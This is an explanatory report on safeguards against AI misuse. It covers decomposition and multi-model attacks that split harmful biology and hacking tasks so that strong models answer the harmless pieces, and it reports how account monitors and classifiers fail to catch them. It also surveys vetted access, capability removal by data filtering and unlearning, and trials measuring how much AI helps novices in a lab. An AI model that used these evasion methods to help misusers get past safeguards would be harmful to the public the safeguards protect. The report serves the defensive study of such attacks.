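Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, first needed questions on which a misuser would benefit from a strong model. Existing test questions were often too easy, or so mild that well-protected models answered them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and hacking to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on its answer, a well-protected model refused it, and two weaker open-weight models usually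 got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, the strong models agreed on 4,042, and the well-protected model refused 1,227 of those. The final set had 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

The simulated attacker had a weak open-weight model with no safeguards and could make up to 12 requests to a strong model for each question. This table gives the share of the biology questions answered correctly.

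| Strong model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition helped most against GPT-5, the model that best resisted ordinary jailbreaks. The gap between 19% and 51% is too large to be chance, though with only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Some of the correct answers were guesses. The researchers chose questions that weak models failed, so the results apply only to cases where an attacker needs help. The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller.

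Even when asked the smaller questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% and GPT-5 only 48%. An account monitor could have counted the unanswered questions, although not all of them would necessarily have looked suspicious.

Brown and colleagues then tested how well defences could tell harmful requests from harmless ones on similar topics. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a small open-weight classifier, had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposed requests. Training it on examples from the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

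The researchers' main defence adds memory. For each user, it keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of 10 to 400, and a model reads them together to decide whether the user is harmful. Memory raised the AUC for detecting decomposition only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. Recognising a project from its parts evidently requires a capable model, so this kind of monitoring may improve as models become more capable.

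Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because harmless requests can push harmful ones out of a short history. But when harmful requests were a small share of a user's total, false alarms rose considerably for every detector tested. A long history contains more harmless requests that happen to look suspicious, which makes harmless and harmful users harder to tell apart.

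A detector with an AUC of 0.86 would also flag many innocent people on a service with many users. If the scores of harmless and harmful users follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 21% of misusers when set to wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Among a million users who include 100 misusers, it would flag about 21 misusers and 10,000 innocent people. A developer could use such a detector to choose accounts for closer review, but couldn't reasonably ban people based on it alone. The harmless users in the experiment asked about sensitive science, so ordinary users should be easier to tell apart from misusers.

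Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reported better detection in a newer benchmark, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, which tested 17 set-ups for monitoring AI agents. In its decomposition tests, which split each harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95. On the bell-curve assumption, that means catching about half of misusers at a 1% false-alarm rate. The two benchmarks are hard to compare because these monitors saw a whole task in one continuous record, while Brown and colleagues' defence had to piece together separate requests. A language model also simulated the conversations and the results of the agent's actions, and real ones may be messier.

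The monitors were much worse at flagging misuse at the right time than at detecting it. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 would be too late to protect that victim. Every monitor did poorly by this measure on decomposed tasks. The measure penalizes early and late flags equally, which is harsh on early flags if the developer responds to them only by looking more closely. Late flags matter more as automation speeds up attacks, because a ban the next morning would come after the attack had finished and could only prevent later ones.

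### Work divided between models

An attacker can also split a task between models from different developers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether this could achieve what no single model would. A strong model with good refusals did the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model with poor refusals did the easy but malicious part.

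In one experiment, researchers tried to get models to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus almost always refused, and Llama 2 70B usually wasn't capable enough. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. To check that combining models mattered, the researchers also split the task into parts and gave them all to the same model, which barely helped these two.

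The advantage depended on the models and was much smaller for Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 graded the results, and the researchers acknowledge that security professionals would have been better judges. The models tested are also old. Today's open-weight models can do far more alone, so attackers need help with fewer parts of a task, but they can also hand harder parts to a strong model.

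Claude never produced anything malicious in this experiment, so an output classifier would have had nothing harmful to block. Account monitoring doesn't obviously help either, since the account contains a few ordinary programming questions. Automation makes the method easier for a low-skill actor because software can decide how to divide the work. In other experiments, Jones and colleagues had the weak model make that decision.

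Real misusers combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that the distillers spread their activity over several providers to avoid detection at any single point.

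Developers can respond by sharing information. After the July campaign, OpenAI said the weakness also existed in other companies' models and passed details to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, according to Johnson. Other developers can use a jailbreak's text to block it and account details to ban the same attacker. Someone using one false identity at four companies could then lose all four accounts after a ban at one. Shared bans would also make mistakes worse, since an innocent person could lose access to every major service at once.

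Sharing works only if the different parts of the task run on hosted services. In the experiment with Llama 2, the malicious half could run on the attacker's own computer, in which case all the developers together would see only the harmless half.

### Vetted access

Many requests about hacking are legitimate when a security professional makes them and dangerous when a criminal does. No classifier can settle this from the text alone, so developers have begun to check who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

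- Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get the same model with classifiers that refuse less security work, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works. OpenAI still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.
- A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks, with stronger identity checks and closer control of accounts.

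OpenAI says the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive, and is not much more capable. Approval to use it therefore gives a security professional much of what a hacking jailbreak would give a criminal. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that the company had added two tiers, Blue and Red, and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users only. Anthropic similarly restricts Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

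Vetting also makes monitoring of ordinary accounts more accurate. Suppose 1,000 ordinary accounts a week have many hacking-related flags, and 900 of them belong to security professionals and 100 to attackers. If 600 of the professionals move to vetted accounts, attackers' share of the flagged accounts rises from 10% to 25%. The developer can then review the remaining 400 accounts more closely. It can also set stricter limits for ordinary accounts, because legitimate users can apply for vetted ones.

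Identity checks establish who a user is, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular system. A real security consultant could use an authorised tool against a company they don't have permission to test, by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access requires more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether their work is authorised.

### Privacy, exclusion and misuse of trusted accounts

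Monitoring requires developers to keep conversations that may contain medical details, legal problems or trade secrets, and identity checks add passports and other documents to what a thief could steal. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software do the first review, letting staff read only flagged conversations, and deleting the rest after a fixed time. An outside company could also verify documents and send the developer only the result. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers could rely partly on the identity checks that banks already have to make. These measures limit the harm to privacy, but conversations can still leak while they are stored.

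Vetting can exclude people with good reasons for their requests but no employer to vouch for them, such as students, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, but subsidies don't help people who can't prove who they are. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited time to use advanced AI before strong hacking capabilities become widely available, which makes slow vetting bad for security as well as unfair. It is probably best to require identity checks only for the riskiest capabilities.

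Attackers can steal, rent or buy an account that somebody else has verified, and this becomes more attractive as safeguards improve. If finding a jailbreak costs $50,000, an attacker would pay $5,000 for a vetted account that permits the same work. Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, while organisations may instead confirm that they have such protection. This makes theft harder but does not stop an approved user from lending or selling access. Partners and suppliers are another weak point. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. Developers therefore have to monitor vetted accounts too, looking for sudden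 changes in location, volume or type of work.

Some business customers insist on zero retention, meaning the developer stores none of their requests or answers. Banks and hospitals may have good legal reasons for this, but it removes the records that most monitoring depends on. Anthropic chose to require retention for Fable 5 and said the change caused real difficulties with customers. A less drastic option is to keep the number of flags and the classifier's reasons for them, but not the text. This would catch a search for a jailbreak that triggers many flags, but it wouldn't let the developer go back and find people who had used a finished jailbreak.

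Zero retention is riskiest when the customer is a service with thousands of users. The developer may then see only a single account, and banning it would cut off all of those users. A developer could offer zero retention only to customers that identify and monitor their own users and remove misusers when asked. But the developer would then depend on the customer to do this well, and a reseller that earns money from every request has little reason to monitor its users closely.

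## Experiments on keeping dangerous capabilities out of models

Refusals, classifiers and account bans are meant to keep people from getting a model's dangerous knowledge, but they leave it in the model. Capability removal would take it out, so someone who got past every other safeguard would find little they could misuse.

### The argument for removal

The argument runs as follows:

1. Safeguards on a hosted model hide a dangerous capability without weakening it.
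2. Automated jailbreaking makes hiding unreliable.
3. Nobody can unlock a capability that the model lacks, so developers should keep the most dangerous ones out.

The evidence that safeguards only hide capabilities is strong, because the best Claude models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all their ability when jailbroken. The claim about automation holds for weakly defended models but only partly for the best defended ones.

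Almost by definition, nobody can unlock a capability that a model doesn't have. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. In practice, this defense works only if developers can remove a capability without ruining the model and attackers can't put it back. Most of the experiments test one of these two conditions.

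Removal is attractive because its value doesn't depend on how long jailbreaking takes. In the earlier hypothetical case of 1,000 attempts, the assistant added 314 successes when jailbreaking took an hour. If removal increased the time the task took with the jailbroken assistant from 100 hours to 200, the assistant would add only about 84. If jailbreaking also took 150 hours, the assistant would save no time.

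### Filtering, unlearning and removable knowledge

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then shape its behaviour through fine-tuning, which uses much less data.

Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining. A filter can drop whole documents or only some of their tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Dropping tokens keeps more harmless text, because a dangerous passage may be only a few sentences in a long, otherwise ordinary article.

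Unlearning adjusts a trained model until it does badly on dangerous material. One common technique scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes such text. Unlearning takes much less computation than training a new model, but the dangerous knowledge often remains in the model.

A newer approach confines dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Training text can normally change any of the model's parameters, but *Gradient Routing* (2024) lets text on a chosen topic change only a designated set of them. Knowledge from related text that nobody has labelled tends to end up in those parameters too, so labelling mistakes matter less than they do with filtering.

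*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this technique to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The technique removed more biology than filtering did for the same level of general knowledge, but reaching that level took about 6% more compute.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the most detailed public test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some of them, they filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data.

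The filter began with a list of keywords that an AI model had extracted from relevant scientific papers. About 8% of pretraining documents contained at least two of the terms. The stronger version of the filter removed all of these documents. The weaker version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Every version added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

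O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so the team kept only those that three other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

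| Training data | Multiple choice | Options not shown together | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On ordinary multiple choice, filtering removed 40–50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, so the filtered models apparently kept some of the knowledge or some skill at eliminating wrong answers. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weaker filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test and probably doesn't mean filtering improves a model.

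These models were weak even by the standards of 2025. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public biology questions, and they never turned any of the models into a chatbot. The experiment shows that a developer can cheaply keep a small model from learning certain facts, but not whether a much stronger model would find a way to do without them.

### Anthropic's experiment and larger tests

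Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Accuracy on questions about these weapons was 30.8% with filtering and 33.7% without it, and filtering caused no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

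Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. If the published margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%. Even the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that would score much higher.

Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on documents that AI models had written for the purpose. The best was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it only to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without a filter, although the filter was meant to lower its score. They suspect this happened because the AI-written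 test documents were too unlike real ones.

Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered individual tokens from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they dropped whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology but none in unrelated subjects.

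*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tests GRAM, a method for making knowledge removable, on models with up to 5 billion parameters. In the paper's most realistic test, a model with 800 million parameters had a separate small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed much more knowledge than filtering the data did.

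All of these models are far smaller than the ones people worry about. The trend with scale is encouraging, but it covers only models that can barely answer exam questions, and most of the measurements are of how well they predict text.

### What developers say they do

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, especially for hazardous biology. It reused filters built for GPT-4o, so it had evidently filtered a hosted model's data too. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also roughly halved the data from several biology datasets.

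OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for biological and hacking misuse to see what an attacker could do with it. In both fields, the fine-tuned model stayed below the High level in the company's safety policy. This is reassuring about that model but shows little about the effect of filtering, because OpenAI published no comparison with an unfiltered version, and the model might have stayed below High without filtering.

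Developers of specialised biological models also filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

Shilov and colleagues cite Meta and Anthropic among the large developers that filter training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none said precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large AI companies could certainly do such work but are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

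A member of Anthropic's safeguards staff has since explained why the company doesn't rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had small effects, and a larger effect would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic prefers classifiers, which it can update whenever someone finds a new jailbreak. The staff member gave no data, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no production model uses GRAM, the removable-module method, and that possibly none ever will.

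### Knowledge supplied in a prompt or by search

A model that never learned a fact can still use it after reading it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could see the relevant abstract. This is the most serious limit of filtering for hosted models, because any user can paste in a paper, and many current models can search the web themselves.

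O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the paper gains little from a model that repeats its contents. This is fair for simple facts, but a strong model might also combine 20 papers, notice which one is wrong and explain the result to a novice. Their test can't show how much that would help, because they designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who has the abstract.

Unlearning does better here. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, and the models treated this way often failed even when given the answer. Against attacks that changed only the prompt, circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well overall, and combining them worked best. A developer of a hosted model therefore has reason to use both.

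Filtering may also make attackers easier to catch. Someone who jailbreaks an unfiltered model can ask short, disguised questions and let the model supply the dangerous details. With a filtered model, those details have to come from the prompt or search results, where a classifier can detect them. Low-skill attackers also lack the expertise to know which papers to supply. A model that searches well could find the papers for them, so developers would have to filter or monitor its searches too.

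### Relearning through further training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the missing material. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text their small models needed to match a model that had kept its knowledge of biology. They needed 13 million tokens after unlearning, and between 85 and 92 million after filtering the training data or deleting the part of the model dedicated to biology.

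The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step run costs only about $50 in computing.

Their own experiment provides more direct evidence for this. They trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out the proteins of viruses. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. That was three to six times the cost for a model slightly less than a quarter the size. If the cost kept rising in proportion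 to size, restoring the ability in a model 100 times larger would cost around $8,000, though this extrapolates far beyond the data.

Good training data may be harder to get than computing power. Protein sequences are public, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would be harder to assemble. A low-skill actor probably couldn't assemble it, but an expert has to do so only once and can then share the retrained model with everyone.

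Roland and colleagues tested their method against an attacker with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*. They acknowledge that an attacker with more tokens would probably recover part of what they removed.

None of this helps an automated attacker on a hosted service, who can only send prompts and can't retrain the model unless the developer sells fine-tuning or somebody steals the model. Discussions of removal often concentrate on fine-tuning because the research developed around open-weight models, but search and reasoning matter more for automated jailbreaking.

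### Inference from general science

A capable model might rediscover knowledge that its developers removed. Human scientists discovered all of this knowledge from more general principles, and a model that knows those principles could perhaps retrace some of their steps. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised this worry about removable modules in the question *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*.

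There is some evidence from small models that filtered models get better at the removed subjects as they grow. In GRAM's tests, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues add that they were still better at the removed subjects than smaller filtered models. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar when they increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without viral proteins gained about 36% as much skill at predicting viral mutations as unfiltered models did, though this estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%.

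Removal may therefore delay a dangerous capability rather than prevent it permanently. As an illustration, if developers quadrupled their training compute every year and the slowdown from filtering stayed fixed, they would make up for a 30-fold slowdown in about two and a half years and a 7,000-fold slowdown in more than six. The delay would be longer if the slowdown grew with scale, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiment, and might be shorter for models that reason for hours before answering.

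But Maiwald and colleagues also found that when they removed only some virus families, the models mostly stayed bad at those families and didn't infer the missing knowledge from the others. Detailed facts that depend on experiments are probably hard to deduce, and much of what makes a pathogen dangerous may consist of such facts. Nobody has published a good test of whether a frontier model can rederive them.

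### What filtering costs legitimate researchers

Much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines is also needed to make a biological weapon. A filter that removes enough of it to stop someone from making a weapon may therefore make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed models' abilities in ordinary chemistry and biology.

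Filters also flag harmless text by mistake. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Average scores on general tests can hide the resulting loss of knowledge, because few of the questions cover subjects close to the filtered one.

Refusals raise a similar problem. *BioTIER* (2026) describes how some safety measures refuse broad categories of biology, while more permissive ones risk letting dangerous information through. But a developer can quickly loosen an overcautious classifier or switch it off for a vetted laboratory, whereas a scientist studying a virus that was filtered out of a model's training data has to wait for another model. Developers also have to decide what to filter before training starts, when they know least about what the finished model will be able to do.

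*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in the model but inserting a marker before hazardous sentences during training, so that the model learns both the science and which parts of it to refuse to discuss. This might improve refusals while hindering researchers less, but automated jailbreaking could still extract the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford found that a token-filtered model can still learn to refuse, although one might expect it to be bad at this because it can't recognise the danger. After refusal training, it refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model trained with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

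### Why biology and cybersecurity differ

Some dangerous biological knowledge consists of particular facts and methods in a fairly small number of specialised papers, and a model can be useful to most biologists without it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on this kind of precise knowledge. It has worked less well on general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

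General biology includes much of what a weapon-maker would need, so the separation between dangerous and harmless knowledge is far from clean. But a developer can still choose a cutoff and remove what falls beyond it.

In cybersecurity, it is hard to see how to separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones. To find flaws, a model has to read code, predict what a program will do and work out why it fails, and it needs the same skills to program well. A defender checking a repair has to know how to trigger the flaw, just as an attacker does. A filter could remove hacking tutorials and malware samples from the training data, but the model would still learn these skills from millions of ordinary bug fixes. It also needs to memorize few facts, because it can often examine the target program directly.

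*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its unlearning method cut the success rate of open-ended harmful requests to one small model by 91%. But the model's accuracy on hacking questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. It had mostly learned to refuse, which gives an automated attacker one more refusal to get past. In a second model, accuracy on the hacking questions fell substantially, but general knowledge fell too.

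Roland and colleagues found that deleting GRAM's cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting cybersecurity research papers, the kind of text the module had learned from. This is not a clear counterexample, because most of the code in the training data stayed in the main network, and a model could lose the literature on hacking and still be nearly as good at finding flaws.

Removing hacking skill from a model would also hurt defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers do. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that biology may strongly favour attackers, since a capable model might help weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to roll out even in the best case. If so, removing dangerous biology knowledge would sacrifice less protection than removing hacking skill, and it is also more feasible.

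### Alternatives when removal fails

If a developer can't remove a dangerous capability, it can withhold the whole model. Attackers can't jailbreak a model they can't access, but everyone else loses its benefits too, and the protection ends when a competitor releases an equally capable model.

Delaying the release has a smaller downside and can be very useful if defenders get access in the meantime, as they did in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A few months are enough to fix many software flaws but not to develop and distribute vaccines, so a delay of the same length probably helps less in biology.

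The remaining option is to give the full capability only to vetted users, either by restricting the public version with safeguards or by leaving the capability out of it. Anthropic takes the first approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards, so a good enough jailbreak of the public version could expose much of what Anthropic reserves for its partners. If the public version lacked the capability, an attacker would need a vetted account instead.

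Filtering can produce such a pair of models, but the developer has to train both, which is extremely expensive for frontier models. GRAM would need only one training run. With four modules that can each be switched on or off, a developer could offer 16 combinations, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory and nothing extra for the public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which the developer trains one filtered model and gives trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. This approach takes advantage of the model's ability to use what it reads.

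### Removal as the default

The best case for making removal the default starts with its low overhead. In *Deep Ignorance*, it took less than 1% more compute and had little measurable effect on general ability. It also requires no identity checks or stored conversations. Removal fails for different reasons than the other safeguards do. A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals may also get past its classifiers, but no wording can make a model recall a paper that wasn't in its training data. Removal hinders low-skill actors most, because they are the least able to supply the missing knowledge themselves. A developer that waits for proof that removal works at frontier scale will have trained several more models by then, and no available method can reliably remove knowledge from a finished model.

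However, the successful experiments all used small models that couldn't have helped someone make a weapon even without filtering. Frontier models can search, read and reason, so they may be able to find or work out whatever a narrow filter removes from their training data. A broad filter would take useful science away from many people to hinder very few. Nobody outside the companies can check how well their filters work. A developer might also trust its filter too much and spend less on classifiers, which it can at least repair after a failure.

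For hacking, the objections seem decisive at present, so developers will have to depend on controlling access. For biology, it seems reasonable to filter out a narrow set of weapons-related material by default, because this has little downside even if it achieves little. But a developer shouldn't relax its other safeguards because of a filter until it has compared the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, with both jailbroken and given access to search. Multiple-choice questions are a poor way to compare them. It would be better to give each model to a group of novices and see how far each group gets.

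## Trials with novices and experts' forecasts of harm

In summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave novices AI models without safety classifiers and measured how far they got in a real laboratory. Their position was close to that of a low-skill actor with a perfect jailbreak, so the results give some idea of how much jailbreaking could add to biological risk. Other trials have covered hacking and computer-based biology tasks. Trials can't measure the chance of an actual attack, and the main evidence on that comes from surveys of experts and forecasters.

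### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They took a safety course and a four-hour course on using AI models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use.

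The five tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring liquids. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth was measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the internet-only group's actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

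The partial results suggest more benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They added this analysis after low completion rates weakened their planned one, so it deserves somewhat less trust.

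For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate is that novices with AI were 1.32 times as likely to finish as those with the internet alone, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If 1,000 similar novices tried, about 66 would finish with the internet alone and 87 with AI, though the second number could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 155. In the earlier invented example of the uplift model, an unrestricted assistant raised the number from 50 to 368. The trial provides no evidence that the models of 2025 helped novices that much in a laboratory.

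The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways. Participants had 156 hours in total, while a determined person might work for a year, and they couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anybody for help. The 7% could therefore be too high or too low for real attempts.

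### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to write down. A jailbreak can't give someone practice at, for example, keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the explanation, since a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

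The participants also weren't very good at using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so using it better might not have made much difference. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

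*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, attributes more of the failure to the models. It re-examined the DNA assembly task, which starts with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

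The success rate among people who had a workable plan was therefore about 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21% (12 out of 56). If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as actually did. This is probably too optimistic, because people who planned well may also have been better at the bench. Even so, poor advice seems to explain many of the failures, and that barrier shrinks as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

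Other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that people overrate the hands-on barrier. They distinguish routine skills, which a novice can learn in days to months, from expert judgment, which takes years, and think the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the routine skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, though the organisers had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few participants managed all three core tasks, so routine skills may be easy to learn one at a time and still hard to combine under time pressure.

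The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only in the trial's final weeks. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every newer model tested did better than the median human expert on three computer-based tasks. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That judgment concerns people who already have staff and laboratories, so it doesn't imply that a novice with a jailbreak would get much further than the novices of 2025.

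Repeating the trial for each new model isn't practical. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which companies released four frontier models. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release, and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define. The lack of trials with experts is a serious gap, because a trained biologist who can't jailbreak a model may gain more from automated jailbreaking than a novice does.

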